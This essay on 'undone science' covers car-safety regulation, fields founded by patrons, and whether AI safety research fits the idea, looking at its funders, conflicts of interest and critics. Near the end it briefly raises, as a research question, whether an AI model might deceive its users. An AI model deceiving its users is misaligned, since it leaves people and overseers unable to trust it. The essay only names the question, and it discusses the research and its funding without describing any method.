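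Test dummies developed in a similar way. The Act required objective criteria. In 1972 a federal appeals court sent back a rule on automatic crash protection because the agency had described its dummy too vaguely to give repeatable results. The following year the agency adopted a detailed specification, based on a dummy that GM had developed. Since 1975 the agency has kept a national file on fatal crashes, which lets researchers check whether equipment that works in the laboratory saves lives on the road.

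The legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argue in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that the courts' demands also pushed the agency away from writing standards and towards recalling defective cars. A recall requires proof of a defect but seldom new knowledge about how people are injured.

The first standards needed little new research. The agency took most of them from the government's purchasing list and the industry's existing practices, and it issued about half of the first decade's standards within eighteen months. For steering columns, it could rely on work the companies had already done. After research at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory identified an energy-absorbing column as one of the most promising ways to prevent deaths, manufacturers spent more than eight years developing one, mostly at GM's Saginaw Steering Division. All GM cars and some Chryslers already had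 such columns when the agency was considering the standard.

The company that had refused to support Cornell in 1955 later did much of the research behind one of the most useful safety devices of the period, though no federal standard required it. This is the best evidence against the simple story that crash protection went unstudied until cars were regulated. The Act later put the device in every new car.

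Changes in research spending are harder to establish. Bunch and Kubacki write that before 1966 the industry "budgeted hardly any funds to safety research", and that by 1978 it was spending several million dollars a year on it. They give no annual totals, and GM's corrected figure for 1964 would be far higher than either description. Spending on crash-injury research almost certainly rose, because companies had to pass new tests, but nobody can say by how much without comparable accounts.

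### What the tests left out

Standards also influenced what researchers neglected, because engineers who have to pass a test will naturally work on whatever it measures. In *Designing to the Test*, Vinsel complains that historians have paid little attention to performance standards, although regulators have long used them.

For example, the federal standard for airbags required a test in a 30-mile-per-hour crash into a barrier, with an unbelted dummy the size of an average man. An airbag has to inflate quickly and forcefully to catch such a dummy in time. In the 1990s airbags killed dozens of people, mostly children and small adults sitting too close to them. Regulators later added dummies the size of a small woman and of children. Researchers could have studied these groups earlier, but manufacturers could meet the standard without that research.

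Pedestrians received even less attention. Haddon and Goddard's description of the second collision included a pedestrian hitting the outside of the car, but the main American crash standards dealt with the people inside. By the early 2000s Europe had begun to regulate the design of car fronts to protect pedestrians. Research in the United States had almost stopped, although about 6,700 American pedestrians and cyclists died in crashes in 2000.

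An old standard can also get in the way of a new technology. In 1974 GM wanted to develop a driver airbag, but redesigning the steering wheel to hold one made it difficult to meet the steering column standard. GM had to ask the agency for an exemption, which it sensibly granted in 1975.

Critics found similar faults in the government's own research. Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm, interviewed people from industry, government and public interest groups for a study published in 1976. The interviewees complained that the agency spent too much on demonstrating equipment and too little on long-term studies of why people were hurt, because its administrators wanted quick results. These are opinions, some of them from companies that disliked the agency's rules. The study also concluded that the programme had achieved much of its original aim of getting known safety ideas into use. Applying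 old research saved lives but left less money for studying new questions.

### How many lives?

NHTSA (2015) estimates that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. The number saved each year rose from 115 to 27,621. The agency used its estimates of how well each device works to calculate how many more people would have died without any of them.

NHTSA's total includes lives saved by equipment that companies installed before a standard required it, and by improvements that no standard ever required, so it isn't an estimate of what the Act achieved. Seat belts account for more than 330,000 of the lives, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*, but they work only when people wear them. By 2012, 86% of people wore them, largely because of state laws and years of publicity. The death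 rate in cars and light trucks fell by 81% over the whole period, but Safety+Health's *NHTSA* reports that the agency named technology as only one of four main reasons.

Advocates give larger estimates, such as the Center for Auto Safety's 2015 claim that the legal changes had saved more than 3.5 million lives since 1966. That figure presumably comes from assuming that deaths per mile driven would otherwise have stayed at the 1966 rate. This method attributes to the Act the effects of better roads, better emergency medicine and less drunk driving. It also leaves out the earlier trend. Deaths per mile had fallen by more than half between 1940 and 1962, before any federal standards, though they then began to rise.

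Ronan's estimate that the delay in adopting belts after 1956 caused 200,000 deaths has a similar problem. It relies on Ford's claim that belts could halve the number of deaths, which assumes that nearly everyone would have worn them, but few people did in 1960.

Lawsuits also put pressure on manufacturers. Since the early 1970s, people have been able to sue a manufacturer for the additional injury that a defect caused in a crash, as the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) explains. This shifted some of the cost of those injuries to manufacturers. The lawsuits began only a few years after the first standards, so it is very hard to separate their effects from those of the standards.

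According to a letter in American Scientist, road deaths fell by an average of 49% in Britain, Canada and Australia between 1979 and 2002, but by only 16% in the United States. The writer blames the American belief that safer cars are the answer, and calculates that about 200,000 fewer Americans would have died if the country had kept pace. The comparison does not account for how much driving increased in each country, and cars became more crashworthy in all four. Still, it suggests that after decades of blaming drivers and neglecting the car, Americans may have relied too much on safer cars and done too little about speeding and drunk driving.

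## How have patrons and scientists founded neglected fields?

Congress gave researchers a reason to study car crashes by requiring safer cars. Other neglected subjects became fields because a foundation paid for them, scientists organised, or patients pressured governments. Nuclear security, by contrast, was already a field when its largest private funder left.

### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

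Molecular biology, the study of living things through the structure and behaviour of molecules such as DNA and proteins, is the standard example of a field that a patron helped to found. Until the Second World War, a few private foundations supported most academic research in the United States, according to *Science Spawned by Foundations*, a short history by the science policy centre CSPO.

At first the Rockefeller charities avoided choosing what scientists worked on. *The Management of Science* (Kohler, 1976), a study of the Rockefeller Foundation's archives, reports that the charities gave $45 million to the natural and medical sciences between 1913 and 1933. Nearly all went into buildings and endowments, mostly at a few strong institutions. The trustees feared that paying for particular projects would look like dictating to science. But by the mid-1920s the universities had outgrown this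 kind of help, and in 1928 the foundation decided to concentrate on research.

The choice of subject owed a lot to chance. Herman Spoehr, a plant physiologist who became director for the natural sciences in 1930, wanted to support the basic science behind agriculture and forestry, but he resigned within a year. His successor, Warren Weaver, had a background in mathematics and physics and believed the future of the physical sciences lay in biology. The foundation's president narrowed Weaver's first, very broad plan to earth science and "vital processes". The trustees dropped earth science in 1934.

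Weaver mainly gave project grants of about $6,700 a year, usually for three years. A typical grant paid physical scientists and biologists to apply a new technique to a biological problem. Harold Urey and a group at Columbia University received one to use heavy water in biological research. In Sweden, Theodor Svedberg got money to develop the ultracentrifuge for biochemistry. The machine spins samples fast enough to separate large molecules. Weaver also paid for fellowships to train researchers. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects. At the typical rate they would have cost about $260,000 a year, very little compared with what the Rockefeller charities had spent on buildings.

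The programme ran from 1933 to 1951, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, and Weaver coined the name "molecular biology" in 1938. *A report on scientific branch creation* notes that scientists who moved into the field still considered it a gamble in the mid-1940s.

Weaver wanted fields with some record of success, where a moderate amount of money would soon produce visible results. Biochemistry, genetics and cell physiology fit these criteria better than the most neglected subjects did. Nutrition already had money from government agencies and drug companies. Biophysics had no agreed set of questions, no recognised departments and hardly any permanent jobs. Weaver called it "an orphan subject" and said that able young physicists hesitated to enter it. The foundation would have had to endow professorships, build laboratories and train recruits to develop the field, and in 1938 it was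 unwilling to do so.

Other sciences lost money because of this concentration. The trustees trimmed fellowships in mathematics and the physical sciences and stopped giving universities unrestricted research money. Simon Flexner, who directed the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, objected in 1934 that a planned programme would close off some subjects and tempt scientists into others to get grants. He also thought it odd for mathematicians and physicists to have so much influence over biology. Raymond Fosdick, the trustee behind the 1928 reorganisation, accepted that a foundation's funds gave it "power to establish trends and styles of intellectual endeavour". He thought good judgement and constant vigilance could prevent abuses, and kept the programme.

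### How much did Weaver's grants change?

Donors give Weaver a great deal of credit. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation establishes molecular biology*, an entry in an almanac of successful giving, credits the foundation with "almost singlehandedly" establishing the new science. Historians have argued about this since 1982, when Pnina Abir-Am challenged the view that the foundation's grants in the 1930s were central to the rise of molecular biology.

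García Deister (2011), in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*, sets out the dispute over the Rockefeller Foundation's role in the development of biology. Abir-Am accepts that the foundation was one of the steadiest funders of this work between 1930 and 1960, and that it sped up the use of physical and chemical tools in biology. But she argues that this doesn't make it responsible for the discipline that formed in the 1960s, after the war had changed how governments funded and directed research. Four historians each published a reply.

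García Deister extends Abir-Am's criticism to accounts of a famous discovery. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod, of the Pasteur Institute in Paris, explained how a bacterium switches on its genes for digesting lactose when lactose is present. Histories of the field often present this as the solution to a fundamental problem that the foundation had picked out decades earlier. García Deister distrusts these accounts because historians who already know the answer can easily conclude that somebody had asked the question from the start.

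In *The Molecular Vision of Life*, Kay (1993) attributes more influence to the foundation and judges it more harshly. Kay argues that leading scientists and their backers systematically directed biology towards a preconceived vision of science and society that suited "technocratic visions of human engineering". Weaver's reports support part of this. In 1934 he asked the trustees whether geneticists could hope to "breed, in the future, superior men", and whether science could bring sex under rational control.

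Robert Sinsheimer, a biophysicist who had taught at Caltech, rejected Kay's account in Caltech's *Letters* column. He argued that molecular biology arose when it did because tools such as X-ray diffraction, isotopes and ultracentrifuges had become available. The foundation paid for several of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States and some of the early work with isotopes, which weakens his argument. He argued more convincingly that Weaver could sell the programme to his trustees as a new science of human behaviour while the biochemists Weaver supported simply wanted to understand proteins.

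Kohler thinks the programme changed biochemistry in particular. Weaver mostly passed over the discipline's established leaders and supported chemists, physicists and physiologists instead, and by the late 1930s a new generation of biochemists could use the new instruments. In 1936 Weaver admitted that much of the money had only added to the quantity of research in his chosen fields, although he believed some projects would not have happened without it.

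That assessment is close to Abir-Am's, and the evidence supports it better than it supports the donors' version. The foundation probably brought new techniques into biology sooner than they would otherwise have arrived, but it's much harder to show that molecular biology wouldn't have existed without it. *Molecular Biology*, a 2023 review, concludes that the field had many origins. In *The molecular vista*, Grote, Onaga and colleagues (2021) are glad to move on from the dispute over origins, and complain that historians have concentrated on genes and overlooked subjects such as nutrition and metabolism.

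### Geneticists who organised themselves

Genetic toxicologists study how chemicals and other agents damage genes and chromosomes. *Chemical Consequences* (Frickel, 2004) traces how scientists built this field from within. Frickel, a sociologist, later led the group that wrote the 2010 article on undone science.

The basic discovery came long before the field. In 1941 Charlotte Auerbach and John Robson found, through wartime research on mustard gas, that chemicals can cause mutations. For the next two decades, geneticists used such chemicals in the laboratory to study genes. In the late 1960s a few of them began to worry that people were exposed to similar chemicals every day in food, cosmetics and medicines. Standard safety tests didn't detect mutations, and parents could pass mutations in their egg or sperm cells on to later generations.

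These geneticists founded the Environmental Mutagen Society in early 1969. It had 87 members that June and 452 a year later. By the end of 1970 it had started a newsletter, held a meeting for 268 people and helped set up a registry of chemicals that cause mutations. By 1976, scientists in North America, Europe and Asia had added eight societies and four journals. They had also organised training workshops and developed dozens of laboratory tests.

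Much of the support came from the federal government, through laboratories where many of these scientists already worked, most importantly Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Companies also sponsored the society's second annual conference in 1971. Unlike the AIDS activists, these campaigners had scientific credentials from the start.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 then included mutations in the testing requirements for new chemicals, and Frickel writes that it effectively created a formal market for the field's knowledge. The Act came only seven years after the society was founded, but thirty-five years after Auerbach and Robson's discovery. In a review of the book, Allen (2005) stresses that scientific knowledge would not have established the field without the social changes of the 1960s.

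The founders had originally warned Congress and the public about damage to the human gene pool, but according to Allen, such warnings gradually became rarer as the field grew, and cancer became the more common worry. This is understandable, since cancer affects people alive now and inherited damage might take generations to notice. The same test can be relevant to both, but a field that depends on regulators for much of its work will probably pay most attention to the harms they are trying to control.

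The field's position in universities may also be less secure than its quick growth suggests. Frickel calls it an "interdiscipline", a field that survives through regular exchange with several others. Interdisciplines usually have centres and programmes instead of departments, so they have less control over academic jobs than older disciplines do.

### Rare diseases and the advantage of a shared label

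The European Union calls a disease rare if it affects fewer than one person in 2,000, and the United States if it affects fewer than 200,000 people nationwide. A company may have little hope of recovering the cost of a drug for so few people, and researchers may struggle to find funding or enough patients to study.

Doctors have identified about 7,000 rare diseases, which together affect 6–8% of Europeans at some point in their lives, according to *How does 'undone science' get funded?* (Rushforth, Yegros-Yegros and colleagues, 2016). The diseases have little in common medically, but the shared label let patient groups speak for enough people to make the diseases a political priority.

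Governments added money and incentives to the efforts of patient groups and charities. The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 offered companies tax credits for clinical trials of drugs for rare diseases, and seven years of exclusive sales for an approved drug. The European Union followed in 2000 with a law that offers ten years of exclusive sales. The EU has also included rare diseases in its research programmes since 1994. In 2009 it recommended national plans for rare diseases, which France, Greece and Portugal already had.

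Rushforth and colleagues studied which funders supported the resulting research. They searched for disease names from Orphanet, a European registry, in biomedical papers that researchers in Britain, France, the Netherlands and Spain published between 2009 and 2015. They then sorted the papers by the funders the authors thanked, and compared how often other scientists cited them. The citation score adjusts for a paper's field and year, and a score of 1 is the world average.

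Britain produced the most papers, followed by France, with the Netherlands and Spain roughly equal. National funders played an especially large role in Britain. In France and Spain, the largest group of papers named no funder, although that group was shrinking. In all four countries, papers without a named funder had the lowest citation scores. Most groups of funded papers scored between the world average and about 60% above it, and British papers with both national and European funding scored roughly twice the average.

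This doesn't show that the funding made the research better. Funders try to pick strong teams, whose papers would probably have attracted more citations anyway, and some authors forget to thank a funder. The study also has no figures from before rare diseases became a priority, and no comparison with common diseases.

The researchers counted charities together with national agencies, and companies together with foreign public funders. This is a more serious problem for the question in the paper's title, because the results can't show how much patients' own fundraising contributed. Rushforth and colleagues call the paper work in progress and planned to separate these groups later. They had also left out alternative names for the diseases, and the registry counts malaria as rare because it is rare in Europe.

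The study doesn't cover which topics lost out, but orphan-drug laws have an obvious bias. They reward companies for products they can sell, and offer much less to researchers who want to study patient care or a disease whose cause is still unknown.

### Nuclear security loses its largest private funder

Nuclear security researchers look for ways to keep bomb material out of the wrong hands and to reduce the danger of nuclear war. The MacArthur Foundation was their largest philanthropic funder until 2020. Its withdrawal reportedly cut charitable funding for the field from about $50 million a year to $30 million. If these figures are correct, MacArthur had supplied about two fifths of the money. The figures exclude government spending. Governments spend far more on preventing nuclear war, mostly through defence departments, but are unlikely to pay outsiders to lobby against their own policies.

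MacArthur had funded experts and the organisations that employed them. Some of its earlier grants supported work that led to the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet republics secure and dismantle nuclear weapons. In its last years in the field, the foundation bet heavily on reducing the world's reliance on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the main materials for nuclear bombs. The timing was bad, partly because the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018.

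Outside evaluators hired by MacArthur saw no clear path from this strategy to its long-term goals, though they warned against applying their findings to the foundation's other nuclear grants. People still dispute whether MacArthur left because of weak results or because its internal priorities had changed.

Other donors did not fill the gap at first. The Future Fund planned to give about $10 million a year, which would have replaced half the loss, but its money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022. Longview Philanthropy had hired two specialists to choose grants and was left with only about $500,000 for them to give away in 2023. Open Philanthropy concentrated on AI safety and biosecurity and did not enter the field. The upheaval might make room for new ideas, as some people thought, but experts who have spent decades learning about nuclear weapons may not come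 back once they have found other work.

The Rockefeller Foundation treated anthropology similarly. Jones-Kern (2008) recounts that the foundation gave some existing grant holders shrinking payments for a few years and ended all funding by 1940. Anthropologists had received only 4% of the nearly $55 million that two Rockefeller charities gave to the social sciences between 1918 and 1940. Anthropology survived, presumably because universities continued to employ anthropologists, a protection that policy experts lack at organisations that depend on grants.

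### Who pays after the founders?

Molecular biology, genetic toxicology and rare-disease research all attracted a second source of money. By the 1950s, government and industry were funding molecular biology on a much larger scale, and Weaver himself drew up the plan for the Rockefeller Foundation to move on to agriculture. According to CSPO, he had not wanted federal money to displace the foundation's. Chemical companies needed mutation tests to satisfy regulators, and drug companies could make money from orphan drugs. Governments are the main users of much nuclear security research and often dislike its conclusions, so it has no comparable customer and may need donors indefinitely.

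The new funders also had their own reasons for paying, which helps explain why, decades later, a field wasn't always studying what its founding patrons and scientists had wanted. Weaver's trustees had hoped for a science of human behaviour, and the founders of the Environmental Mutagen Society had wanted above all to protect future generations.

In molecular biology and genetic toxicology, scientists had useful methods before the main expansion began. Auerbach and Robson's discovery was decades old when geneticists began to campaign, and Weaver looked for techniques that were ready to use. Choosing fields this way is sensible for a patron who wants results within a few years, but it works against the fields that most need help. Weaver considered biophysics a poorer investment than biochemistry because it needed more help.

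### The attempts that people forget

These examples are a biased sample, because people write histories of fields that succeeded and donors collect stories about successful donors. Suppose foundations try to start twenty fields and four flourish. A historian who studies those four may find a determined patron, a new society and a new journal in each case, and conclude that this is how to found a field. If the other sixteen had the same things, the conclusion is wrong, because only one in five fields that had them succeeded.

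A fairer test would start with everything a foundation tried, including the programmes it abandoned. Even Weaver's programme, which is famous for the part that worked, looks less impressive by that standard. In 1933 it included hormones, vitamins and the biology of sex, and he told the trustees that such research might help to "rationalize human behavior". By the mid-1930s, exaggerated claims for hormone treatments had already provoked a reaction, and in 1937 the foundation moved these subjects out of Weaver's division.

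Green chemistry took off slowly. By 2002 chemists could make the painkiller ibuprofen without producing formaldehyde and cyanide, and dry-clean clothes with carbon dioxide instead of a hazardous solvent. But Woodhouse and colleagues judged that the chemical industry was changing more slowly than technology and cost allowed. They blamed general ignorance of such alternatives and the way the industry and its funders set research priorities.

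Their account is brief and more than twenty years old, and green chemistry has grown a good deal since then, so the case is better evidence of delay than of failure. Research on chlorine substitutes is a closer example of a stalled field, since its main advocates gave up their campaign in the mid-1990s, before any comparable effort had begun.

Green chemistry and genetic toxicology both had committed scientists and methods that worked. The geneticists also had federal laboratories, and within seven years they had a law that made companies need their results. American chemical companies in 2002 had no similar obligation to replace a hazardous process when a safer one existed. That may explain much of the difference in speed, though two cases are too few to prove it.

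## Does AI safety fit the idea when its backers are rich and inside the industry?

Unlike green chemistry in 2002, AI safety has billionaires who want the research done. Several of them have also put money into the companies whose products worry them. The 2002 definition of undone science depends on who has money, so taken literally it excludes a field like this. The 2010 definition depends on who identifies the gap, which leaves the question open, but it was written with Greenpeace and people who live beside refineries in mind, rather than rich backers such as a co-founder of Facebook.

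### The patrons

That co-founder is Dustin Moskovitz. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of the money for Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and is by far the largest funder of AI safety. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest for people who seek or give grants, estimates how much each funder gave in 2025 and would give in 2026.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
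|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funders | about $29 million | at least $50 million |

Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder passes it on through another. The rows add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The 2025 total is nearly three times the round figure of $200 million used earlier for outside funding, but it also includes policy work and training courses. Using it would change the ratio of outside funding to research compute at OpenAI and Anthropic from 1:60 to about 1:22.

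Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) supports a figure of this size. It puts climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023, roughly twenty times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety.

Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who made a fortune from the sale of Skype, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2025 the fund recommended $34 million in grants, 86% of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Tallinn also invested early in DeepMind, sat on its board, and later led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic too, but he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally.

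Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 could lead to donations much larger than all these sums. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the offering price. One per cent of that pledge would be twice what all the funders in the table gave in 2025. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the offerings by Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charities in the world.

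Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and some will prefer global health or animal welfare. The value of the shares can also change quickly. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion in March 2026, and eight months later they were worth three times as much.

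### How much depends on one funder

Acknowledgements in conference papers are one measure of the field's dependence on Open Philanthropy. Between 2019 and 2026, 120 safety papers at the three large machine learning conferences credited it. The Long-Term Future Fund, the charitable funder credited in the next most papers, had 10.

But by the same count, most safety research doesn't seem to depend on Open Philanthropy. Those 120 papers are about 5% of the total, and 150 of the 954 from 2026 had a link to any tracked safety organisation or funder. The rest presumably relied on universities, public grants or companies.

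These figures probably understate the patrons' influence somewhat. MATS, a training programme that Coefficient Giving supports, led 48 of the papers, more than any other organisation, and a researcher there may thank only MATS. The count also misses most control research, and Coefficient Giving says it has funded Redwood Research, a pioneer of that work. A university researcher who studies interpretability could probably manage without Moskovitz's money, but a small nonprofit that tests models might have to close.

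Relying heavily on one funder also means relying on its judgement. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it holds a large share of the field's philanthropic money and has blind spots. It was slow to act on the view that better AI had made technical safety research more worthwhile, and by 2025 it was "playing catch-up". *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* calls a single dominant funder a single point of failure, and argues that several people who think independently in different organisations will hedge their bets better than the same people in one office.

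Money may no longer be the main constraint. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, a Coefficient Giving staff member writes that each new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that with one fewer hire, that money usually goes unspent for another year. One reader objected that five existing organisations could each use another $10 million. The reply was that some groups want other donors, some could spend more but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, and others are waiting for someone to assess them. If this is right, some safety research remains undone because nobody has had time to read the proposal, which is not the kind of problem the sociologists had in mind.

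### When a company's staff pay the people who check it

Many of Anthropic's staff support effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good and that has shaped much of the AI safety field. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders, Daniela Amodei. In early 2026 he led a revision of the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to do these reviews.

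METR turns down money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. According to Transformer, Epoch AI accepts money from large labs, while the Center for AI Safety and two other groups had no published policy on gifts from lab employees. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* asks what happens when an AI company's employees become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee the company.

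As private donors, Anthropic's founders would count as patrons, but they would still care what the research found. If they gave away 80% of their shares, they would still hold shares worth about $28 billion at the offering price. A charity that kept donated shares would also lose money if its grantees discredited the company.

There is little evidence so far that such interests have changed any grants. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". This is the complaint of a group that didn't get funding, and a funder may simply think that its campaign won't work. Transformer also considers PauseAI unlikely to receive much of the new Anthropic money. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's own main funder, as the publication discloses.)

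Frickel and colleagues describe how mainstream research can capture part of a movement, whose advocates then support the experts' priorities. In British breast cancer fundraising, this happened because advocates deferred to the experts. In AI safety, it could happen through grants if applicants learn which proposals get funded, even if no one tells them what to propose.

### Outspent and unable to steer

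People who think AI safety is undone science can accept all this and still argue that rich backers have failed to get the research done. They can point to Tallinn, who put more than $100 million into over a hundred technology companies, hoping to "displace money that doesn't care" and steer AI towards safety. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023), he concluded, "Plan A failed." None of the labs he had funded signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Anthropic said it never signed petitions.

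Tallinn had a motive to believe that his investments had worked, so his admission is good evidence. But it concerns the companies' direction more than their research budgets. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious lab he had seen, and said it had delayed its chatbot to deal with safety problems. He got some of the safety research he wanted, but the AI race did not slow down.

OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 is further evidence that safety-minded structures can give way to commercial pressure. The board, whose directors had no duty to increase profits, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to TIME, Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, then pressured the board. Altman was back within days. Public shareholders may now add to such pressure at Anthropic. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall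 Street can veto*, reports a warning from Harvard Law that investors could override the company's mission. Anthropic has apparently thought about the problem. Fortune (2026) relays a report that it asks job candidates how they would feel if a safety decision made its stock worthless.

Critics make a strong case that these backers helped create the race they complain about. Tallinn saw the problem when he invested in Anthropic. He told Semafor that another safety-focused lab was welcome but was also "proliferation". A commenter on the recruitment post called Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible" in hindsight. Tallinn has since argued that Anthropic's founders would have raised the same money elsewhere. If so, he is less to blame for the race, but he also never had much power over the company, because it could have found another investor.

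### An elite programme

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the ideas behind the pursuit of AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They argue that developers harm marginalised groups and concentrate power while using the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. On this view, AI safety is part of an elite programme, and the undone science is research on harms people already suffer, such as biased software, poor working conditions for data labellers, and environmental damage.

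Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that building the AI safety community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They examine web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student may find the topic through a reading group, get career advice from the same network, and then write papers for its forums. Agreement among people trained this way is weaker evidence for a conclusion than agreement among people who reached it independently.

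Funders may also favour certain kinds of questions. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* finds that philanthropists in this field focus unusually heavily on technical rather than social issues. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* argues that the AI safety community treats the danger as inherent in AI, separate from how people use it. A funder who thinks this way will prioritise experiments on models over interviews with the workers who label the data.

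Critics can also cite Woodhouse and colleagues, who recommend that activist scholars side with groups that lack money and expertise, because one more expert for an already well-represented side will rarely notice what others have missed. AI safety hardly seems like the side that needs help, since it has hundreds of millions of dollars a year and allies inside the leading companies.

One of the critics' candidates for undone science is an easily overlooked environmental harm, the indirect rebound effects of AI. *The indirect rebound effects of AI as undone science* (Lacroux, Bugeau and Ligozat, 2026), a paper from the March 2026 Luxembourg conference on undone computer science, applies the term to them. An indirect rebound effect occurs when people save resources in one activity and use more in another. If an AI system cuts a company's heating bill and the company spends the savings on flights,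 a study of the system's own electricity use will miss the extra emissions from the flights.

The supporters of AI safety can answer much of this. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label that Gebru and Torres use for these ideologies tells us anything. Even if their history were right, it wouldn't settle whether a model might deceive its users, which is a question about the model. AIDS activists in New York were also mostly white, male and well educated, and the trials they wanted were still missing. (They didn't own shares in the drug companies, though.)

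The two programmes also overlap more than one would expect from their quarrel. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists a separate fairness track, in which specialists such as Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Irene Solaiman advised on how to spend Tallinn's money. This is only a small concession to the critics, since the money still comes from AI safety's patron. But the critics have yet to show that research on present harms gets less money overall, because a list of AI safety funders doesn't include what universities and governments spend on studying bias or energy use.

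### Some parts and not others

A third possibility is that only some safety research is undone. The sociologists' definition applies to areas of research, and one field can contain both done and undone areas, as chlorine research did. Looking at each topic separately also avoids a weakness of the other two views, which infer a lot about the research from who supports it.

This view is easier to defend if AI safety is a broad field. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the simple idea that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI systems, and argues that safety researchers and organisations often think and talk in ways that are in tension with this idea. If we accept it anyway, research on biased hiring software is safety research, and the critics have found a part of the field that its backers neglect.

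People who consider the whole field of AI safety undone science can object that a lab sets one share of compute for safety as a whole, and that a company could use its many interpretability papers to distract from everything it leaves out. The critics can point out that the seventeen topics in the conference count came from people interested in AI safety, and that none is about labour or the environment. Both objections are reasonable, but they are reasons to choose the topics carefully, and a claim about the entire field would hide the same omissions.

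### Is the public a challenger in waiting?

Many people outside this small group of backers share their worry. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

This makes it harder to describe fear of AI as an eccentric belief of the rich. But it doesn't make the public an organised counterpublic, and the respondents didn't name any missing research. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want a law or a pause, or to keep their job, and may have no opinion about interpretability. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a technical community raised the alarm before building a coalition broad enough to turn people's anxiety into political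 action.

Worried citizens also lack the power that AIDS patients had to stop research by refusing to take part. A customer who cancels a chatbot subscription gives up a useful tool and costs the company very little. Residents may be able to block a data centre, but the company can try another town.

The labs' own staff are the closest equivalent to the AIDS patients, because a company can't easily replace hundreds of experienced researchers at once. OpenAI's staff used this kind of leverage in 2023, but to bring back the chief executive whom a safety-minded board had dismissed. They had a financial stake in the company's success, whereas the AIDS patients had a stake in finding out whether the drugs worked.

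The history of car safety is more encouraging for the public, because Congress passed a strong law without an organised movement of crash victims. Widespread concern about AI could make a similar law easier to pass. The public may therefore matter more as voters than by withholding their cooperation, but someone will have to tell them which research is missing.

### The verdict, test by test

The definition of undone science requires someone to have identified the missing research, and specific AI safety topics meet this test better than the field as a whole. The recruitment post for grantmakers calls for a credible scorecard of AI companies and better ways to verify agreements, and METR has said that it needs harder test tasks. But the demand that companies spend a third of their research budgets on safety does not specify what research is missing. Its supporters can fairly reply that nobody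 can list every useful experiment in advance. That may justify a budget, but it does not meet the definition, which is a reason to judge topics separately.

If the danger is real, the benefit would be broad, since a catastrophe would affect everyone. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible will disagree, and a poll can't settle the disagreement. The critics can add that safety research helps companies sell powerful systems that harm poor people. But crash protection also helped companies sell cars, and it saved many of the people inside them. The 2010 definition requires only potential benefit, and most safety research meets that standard. This test most favors those who see the whole field as undone science.

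AI safety projects differ most clearly in feasibility. Researchers could write harder tests now, but nobody knows how to prove that a system far more capable than people will stay under control. Early work on that problem might make it tractable, but until it does, slow progress is weak evidence of neglect.

The test about interests is harder to apply, because the patrons want the research done while the labs control most of the compute and data. The labs have little reason to share conversation logs or fund studies that could discredit a product, and METR's access in 2026 suggests that their secrecy is at least partly a choice. Interests are a good explanation for the neglect of independent audits and research on real use, but a poor one for the neglect of interpretability. If Anthropic shares become the field's main source of charitable funding, the patrons' interests may move closer to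 the labs'.

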